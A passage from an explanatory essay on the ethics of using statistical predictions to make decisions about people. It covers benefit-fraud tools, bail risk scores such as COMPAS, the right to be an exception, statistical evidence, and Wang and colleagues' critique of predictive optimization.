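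An agency's reasons would be more useful if they included details people can check, such as the records it used, the probability it calculated, how often such probabilities have been right, and which fact would change the result. The agency could also be required to prove its case before it takes any money. In all three benefit scandals, people had to disprove a computer's inference while their debt was growing or after their payments had stopped. If the agency has to pay for the investigation and wait for the result, it has a reason to care whether its system's stated confidence is justified.

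## What a person is owed when a machine predicts them

The agencies in those cases acted on inferences that were often false, but people can have grounds to complain even when a forecast is sound. Suppose a housing agency evicts 1,000 tenants because a well-calibrated tool gives each a 90% chance of falling behind on rent next year. About 100 of them would have paid on time. The other 900 can object too, because the agency has evicted them for something they haven't done yet.

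### Treating a choice as already made

One argument is that nobody should treat a person's choice as settled while the person can still make it. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a college that predicts how well applicants will do. The college bases its forecast on the results of earlier students, so it holds an applicant responsible for what other people did. With more details about her, the college can compare her with more similar students, but they are still other people, and she may work harder than they did.

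Their most extreme example is a newborn confined for life because a model predicts that the child will commit murder. They object that too much about a life is unknowable at birth to justify such a harm. This objection depends on uncertainty, so it would weaken if forecasts improved. But suppose a machine could identify newborns with a 99% chance of becoming murderers. Only one in a hundred of the confined children would be harmless, yet punishing any of them would still seem wrong, because none of them has done anything.

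The argument therefore works better against punishment, which responds to something a person did, than against restrictions that carry no blame. Governments quarantine people who may have a dangerous infection, though those people have done nothing wrong and some turn out to be healthy. Most people accept this if the quarantine is short and no harsher than the danger requires. If a court detains someone because of a forecast, that person could claim at least the same terms, and perhaps compensation, since they are giving up their freedom for other people's safety.

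Predicting a person's choice doesn't in itself deny that they are free to make it. Someone who lends a friend money because she expects him to repay it relies on his character but still leaves the choice to him. Prediction conflicts with freedom when nothing the person does can change how others treat them. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that decisions based on fixed characteristics, such as country of birth, take away people's power over their own lives. It suggests that a decision-maker may have a moral duty to use an equally accurate method if one would let people improve their chances by acting differently.

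People may be unable in practice to change even characteristics that are changeable in principle. Some loan applicants, for example, can't afford to move to a neighbourhood that would improve their score. Wang and colleagues cite research by Hardt and Kim, who found that models in many domains were hardly more accurate than models that used only people's circumstances. If so, the predictions mostly reflect those circumstances, and behaving better may do little to change the predictions.

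People also need to know in advance what will be open to them. Wang and colleagues imagine an American state that replaces its minimum driving age with a forecast of each applicant's accident risk. Even if accidents fall, families can't plan to buy a car or move somewhere without a school bus, because they don't know when their children will be allowed to drive. A minimum age is a cruder predictor of accidents, but a 14-year-old knows when they will reach it.

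### Evidence about a group

Suppose 100 people are watching a match and 98 of them climbed in without paying. Nobody knows which two bought tickets. John is in the crowd, so there is a 98% chance he didn't pay, but most people would refuse to convict him on that basis. They would be much more willing to convict him on a video that is right 98% of the time. Yet if a court convicted 100 people on either kind of evidence, it could expect about two of them to be innocent.

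The video relies on statistics too, even though it seems to be about John in a way the crowd figure doesn't. The court trusts it because such videos have usually been right in other cases. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whose work the textbook chapter discusses, makes a similar point about car insurance. An insurer can interpret data from a driver's tracking device only by comparing it with other drivers' data, so this seemingly individual assessment still places her in a group, though a smaller one.

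Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, explain the difference between the video and the crowd figure by asking what would have happened if John were innocent. A belief is "sensitive" if its holder probably wouldn't have held it had it been false. If John had bought a ticket, the video would probably have shown him at the turnstile, and the court would have acquitted him. But the crowd figure would have been practically the same, so a court that relied on it would have convicted him anyway.

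The same difference appears outside the law. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets doesn't know that it has lost, however likely that is, until they check the results in a newspaper. The newspaper can also be wrong, but if the ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed a different number. Enoch and colleagues claim only that, other things being equal, a sensitive belief is better as a belief than an insensitive one. They don't insist that knowledge requires sensitivity.

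They then argue that courts shouldn't value knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers to imagine choosing a legal system for their own children. In one system, courts convict only when they know someone is guilty. In the other, they rely on less respectable evidence but convict fewer innocent people. Choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism, they say, because it would expose the children to more wrongful convictions for the sake of a philosophical nicety.

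They give a practical reason for the law to care about sensitivity. Before the match, John is deciding whether to buy a ticket. If courts convict on the crowd figure alone, they will convict him whether he pays or not, so the law gives him no reason to pay. If they require a video, his choice greatly affects whether they punish him. Sensitivity and the law's incentive to behave well therefore both depend on the court treating John differently if he had acted differently. This may also explain why courts accept DNA matches, although experts state their strength as a probability. If the suspect had been innocent, his DNA would probably not have matched.

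The earlier fraud example shows that sensitivity differs from accuracy. The tool flags only 5% of honest claimants, so its flags look sensitive on average, even though only about 25% of them are correct. The crowd figure is insensitive but right 98% of the time. Whether a particular flag is sensitive depends on what triggered it. If a claimant sent contradictory invoices because she was hiding income, she probably wouldn't have sent them had she been honest. If the tool flagged her because fraud is common in her district, it would have flagged her even if she were honest. Punishing people for living in that district also gives them no extra reason to be honest.

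Past records are a harder case. A burglar can't change his old convictions, so a court that relies on them gives him less reason to avoid the next burglary. But Enoch and colleagues acknowledge that the same practice gives people a stronger reason not to acquire a record. They also accept that insensitive evidence can be acceptable where incentives aren't at stake or where other benefits outweigh them. Their account therefore supports preferring inputs that depend on what a person did, but not banning statistics.

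### Room for exceptions

A rule can be right on average and wrong for someone whose case differs in a way the rule doesn't consider. Cen and Raghavan argue that people have a right to be such an exception. Under this right, a decision-maker can't assume that a rule fits a person just because it is accurate overall. Before harming someone, the decision-maker has to rule out that the person is an exception. A brief check may be enough for a trivial decision, but greater possible harm requires more care.

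American death-penalty law offers a precedent for judging people individually. In 1976, the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime before imposing so serious and irrevocable a punishment. Some states had introduced these sentences partly to make punishment more consistent, but many juries refused to convict murderers when a conviction meant an automatic death sentence.

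Cen and Raghavan argue that the right requires a decision-maker to assess harm, individualisation and uncertainty. Individualisation is how much relevant information about the person the rule takes into account. They suggest measuring it partly by multicalibration, which can reveal errors that cancel out across the population. But more information doesn't always help, because each added detail leaves fewer past cases that resemble the person.

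Because some uncertainty remains however much information the model has, Cen and Raghavan hold that the decision-maker should not harm someone unless it is certain enough to justify the harm. In some cases, no amount of information about the person will make it certain enough.

So far the right resembles the threshold for intervening, which also rises with the harm of a mistake. But the right adds a duty to look for the missing fact and puts the burden of proof on the agency. If a claimant has a 25% chance of having committed fraud, the threshold rule determines whether to stop her payments today. The right would also require someone to phone her or ask for a payslip before stopping the payments.

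Cen and Raghavan distinguish a violation of the right from a mistake. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would hand down some correct sentences, but would wrong even those defendants by using a method unfit for the purpose. A careful decision can also turn out to be wrong without violating the right. People can therefore invoke the right even when the outcome can't be observed, as when a detained defendant can't prove that he would have returned to court.

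Eric Loomis's case shows how hard it can be for a person to challenge a prediction. Wisconsin prosecuted him in connection with a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The sentencing court consulted a risk score whose method was a trade secret, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to an individualised sentence. Wisconsin's supreme court replied that he could have denied or explained the information behind the score. Cen and Raghavan object that this left him to challenge a system he couldn't inspect, and that the system's average accuracy didn't show that it suited his case.

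The right has two weaknesses as a guide to action. Cen and Raghavan advise decision-makers to err towards less harm when uncertainty is high, but sometimes either choice could cause harm, as when a child-protection agency decides whether to remove a child, and the right doesn't settle which risk to take. Searching for exceptions also costs money and intrudes on people's privacy. An agency could investigate a family's finances, friends and medical history to be sure that a rule fits them, and the family might prefer a cruder decision. Cen and Raghavan's proposed legal test allows for some of these burdens. An agency could defend itself by showing that a better decision would have required too many resources or harmed other people disproportionately. The defence would fail if the claimant then identified a workable alternative.

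### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues go further and argue that deciding how to treat people by predicting their futures is illegitimate by default. They don't say everything that legitimacy requires, but they hold that a system must at least do what its developers promise, which is usually to be accurate, fair and efficient. They identify seven flaws that they think developers can't remove by technical means without giving up what makes these systems attractive. The last column below gives an assessment of how much it would help to have better estimates of uncertainty.

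| Flaw | Example | What better uncertainty estimates would do |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A pupil whom a model expects to drop out may just be moving to another city | Little, unless the agency also estimates the effect of each action |
| The recorded outcome differs from the one that matters | Developers use arrests as a stand-in for crimes | Almost nothing, because forecasts of arrests can be perfectly calibrated |
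| The training data don't match the place of use | Courts nationwide use a tool built on a small sample of defendants in Ohio | A good deal, if local outcomes are available for recalibration |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two inputs does nearly as well as COMPAS, which has 137 | Reveal the weakness without removing it |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS has a higher false-positive rate for Black defendants | Very little while base rates differ |
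| People can't effectively contest decisions | Defendants can't correct wrong criminal records that COMPAS uses | Show which cases most need review, but not explain them |
| People adapt to the measure | Defendants can guess the safest answer when COMPAS asks whether a hungry person may steal | Reveal a loss of accuracy once outcomes arrive |

So better uncertainty estimates could fix much of one flaw and make the limits to prediction harder to ignore. They would help least where a model predicts the wrong thing or where the decision itself causes the harm.

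Errors can fall unequally on different groups even when a tool is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a tool gives everyone a risk of either 60% or 20%, both figures are correct in each of two groups, and a court detains everyone at 60%. In the first group, half the people are at 60%, so the court detains a third of those who would not have offended. In the second, only a quarter are at 60%, so it detains 14% of those who would not have offended. People who would not have offended are therefore more than twice as likely to be detained if they belong to the first group. When groups offend at different base rates, a calibrated tool can't in general give them equal rates of false alarms.

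Wang and colleagues base their argument on eight of the 47 systems they found. They chose systems that were widespread, had serious consequences and were well enough documented to study, including COMPAS, the Allegheny tool and ImpactPro. According to the team's summary, *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)*, they also read over 100 papers on the shortcomings of such tools and picked seven criticisms that challenged developers' claims. They looked for evidence of each criticism in each system, and reported at least some in all 56 combinations.

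That evidence is partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations, meaning it comes from a closely related system or from Wang and colleagues' own reasoning. These include all seven flaws in Velogica, a life insurance tool. Wang and colleagues attribute many of these gaps to companies' secrecy, which is a fair complaint, but secrecy doesn't prove that a tool has a flaw. They also didn't choose the eight systems at random, so the results are a good reason to be suspicious of a ninth system but can't establish that it fails.

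This supports a presumption against such systems better than it supports a ban. Wang and colleagues would let a developer overcome the presumption by answering 27 questions about the seven flaws. They demand more justification when the decision-maker is a government, the consequences are severe, or people can't go elsewhere. A travel agency needs little justification for predicting who may want a holiday and advertising to them. They add that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, has equally serious flaws or does other serious harm.

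### Human judges also predict

The case for machine prediction starts from the fact that people already make such predictions. A judge who sets bail is guessing what a defendant will do. Two judges may treat the same defendant differently, and neither can state the probability behind the decision. If a formula makes fewer mistakes, refusing to use it means detaining people who could safely have gone home or releasing people who go on to hurt someone. The people harmed by those mistakes have as much claim to consideration as anyone a machine misjudges. Outsiders can also test a formula on thousands of cases, which they can't easily do with a judge's intuition.

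Written rules have problems too. Johnson and Zhang, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that policymakers rarely state the goals of such rules precisely or test whether the rules achieve them. American housing authorities, for example, put veterans ahead of the households that struggle most to pay rent, without clearly explaining why. Officials who use a predictive model must at least say what they want to predict.

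Psychologists have compared formulas with experts since the 1950s, and the formulas usually do at least as well. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, experts did clearly better in 6% to 16%, and the two were about equal in the rest.

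Dressel and Farid found that COMPAS predicted reoffending no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. When Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020, they got nearly the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms predicted better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when participants weren't told after each case whether they had been right. Judges seldom get such prompt feedback, so the original experiment, which provided it, probably overstated the accuracy of human judgement.

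The best-known evidence on real judges comes from a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They estimated that an algorithm could cut detention by up to 42% without increasing missed court dates, or cut missed court dates by up to 25% without increasing detention. Their main analysis measured missed court dates because New York law told judges to consider only that risk. The judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then missed court.

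Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in leniency between judges, who receive cases more or less at random. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers know how the lenient judges' 90 behaved, so they can let the algorithm detain the ten it rates riskiest and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom strict judges released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 missed court, it chose better than the strict judges did.

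This comparison is convincing, but the headline figures also depend on estimates. They assume the algorithm would release some people whom judges had detained, so the researchers had to estimate those people's behaviour from released defendants with similar records. If a judge detained someone because of a threat made in the courtroom, the records might not show it, and the estimate would be too optimistic. Judges may also have aims other than preventing missed court dates. Ashesh Rambachan later re-examined New York bail decisions with a method that allows for judges' private information and differing aims. He estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic prediction mistakes. That supports Kleinberg's conclusion that some judges predict badly, but it doesn't confirm the 42% figure.

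Another objection is that the study compares only two ways of choosing whom to detain. Wang and colleagues point to research in which simple reminders reduced missed court dates, and argue that a focus on prediction draws attention away from such measures. Real courts may also not follow the algorithm. Megan Stevenson found that when Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores, releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits.

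Giving judges the last word doesn't reliably protect exceptions either. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm and 10% performed better. The Allegheny call screeners who resisted faulty scores show that people can sometimes spot a bad forecast, but a right to human review does little good if the reviewer is usually wrong. An agency would have to measure how accurate its reviewers are, as well as its tool.

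The textbook chapter rejects comparing software with a lone human judge, at least for decisions such as hiring, lending and admissions. Bureaucracies usually make these decisions, and they have rules, shared responsibilities and appeals because individuals are unreliable. If software replaces all of this, evidence that it predicts better than one employee doesn't show that it is better than the whole procedure. A form can also exclude a fact that any visitor would notice. In one American system for allocating home care, an assessor recorded a man as having no foot problems because he was an amputee.

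Consistency can also make errors worse for the person who suffers them. Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about 0.0006%. If all ten use the same tool, it is 30%. Cen and Raghavan make this point about hiring algorithms. It has less force for bail, where a single court makes the decision with or without a machine. On present evidence, the case for statistical prediction is fairly strong where the decision is unavoidable, the tool predicts the right outcome and the only alternative is unaided judgement. But that evidence doesn't show that agencies need to base the decision on a forecast at all.

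### Forecasts used to help

Each of these objections weakens when an agency uses its forecast to offer help. A tenant offered rent support can still pay her rent, and she can accept the offer or refuse it. The agency isn't accusing her of anything, so it matters less that the evidence comes from other tenants, and Enoch and colleagues suggest that statistical evidence isn't suspect at all in some decisions about allocating resources. If she turns out not to need help, the agency has wasted a phone call. If support does 10 units of good when she needs it and wastes 1 unit when she doesn't, offering it is worthwhile once the chance that she needs it passes about 9%, so even a weak forecast can be useful. Wang and colleagues also demand less justification for systems that allocate opportunities than for those that impose burdens.

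But when help is scarce, choosing one person means turning away another. Obermeyer and colleagues found that ImpactPro underestimated how much Black patients would benefit from extra care because it predicted costs, so it could wrongly pass them over. The textbook chapter adds that predicting costs may not have been an innocent mistake. If the health system's real aim was to cut costs, the tool predicted what its owners wanted, and the objection is to their aim.

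Kleinberg and other colleagues had earlier proposed using forecasts to withhold help, by postponing hip and knee replacements for the patients most likely to die within a year of surgery and giving the operations to others. Among the riskiest 10% of patients in Medicare, the American health programme for older people, this would have avoided 10,512 futile operations but delayed surgery for 38,533 patients who would have survived the year. A calibrated tool would therefore have given these patients an average risk of death of about 21%. Somebody may have to wait if operations are scarce, but Wang and colleagues object that the model doesn't take into account how much pain patients are in or what risks they would accept.

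When nobody can predict well who will benefit most, Wang and colleagues suggest a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard, or broad categories that the public can debate. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, American authorities used categories such as age and occupation. Age served partly as a forecast of risk, but health workers came first partly because they had put themselves in danger for others. A model that ranked people only by their risk of death would have left out that reason.

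Help can also turn into control. In Allegheny County, a high score may reflect abuse or poverty. Money could relieve the poverty, but the score leads to an investigation. Wang and colleagues cite Virginia Eubanks's finding that families who feel watched may withdraw from the community networks that could support them. An agency that offers help based on a forecast can reduce this danger by letting people refuse without penalty and by keeping the forecast out of any later decision to punish them, such as evicting a tenant who accepted rent support.
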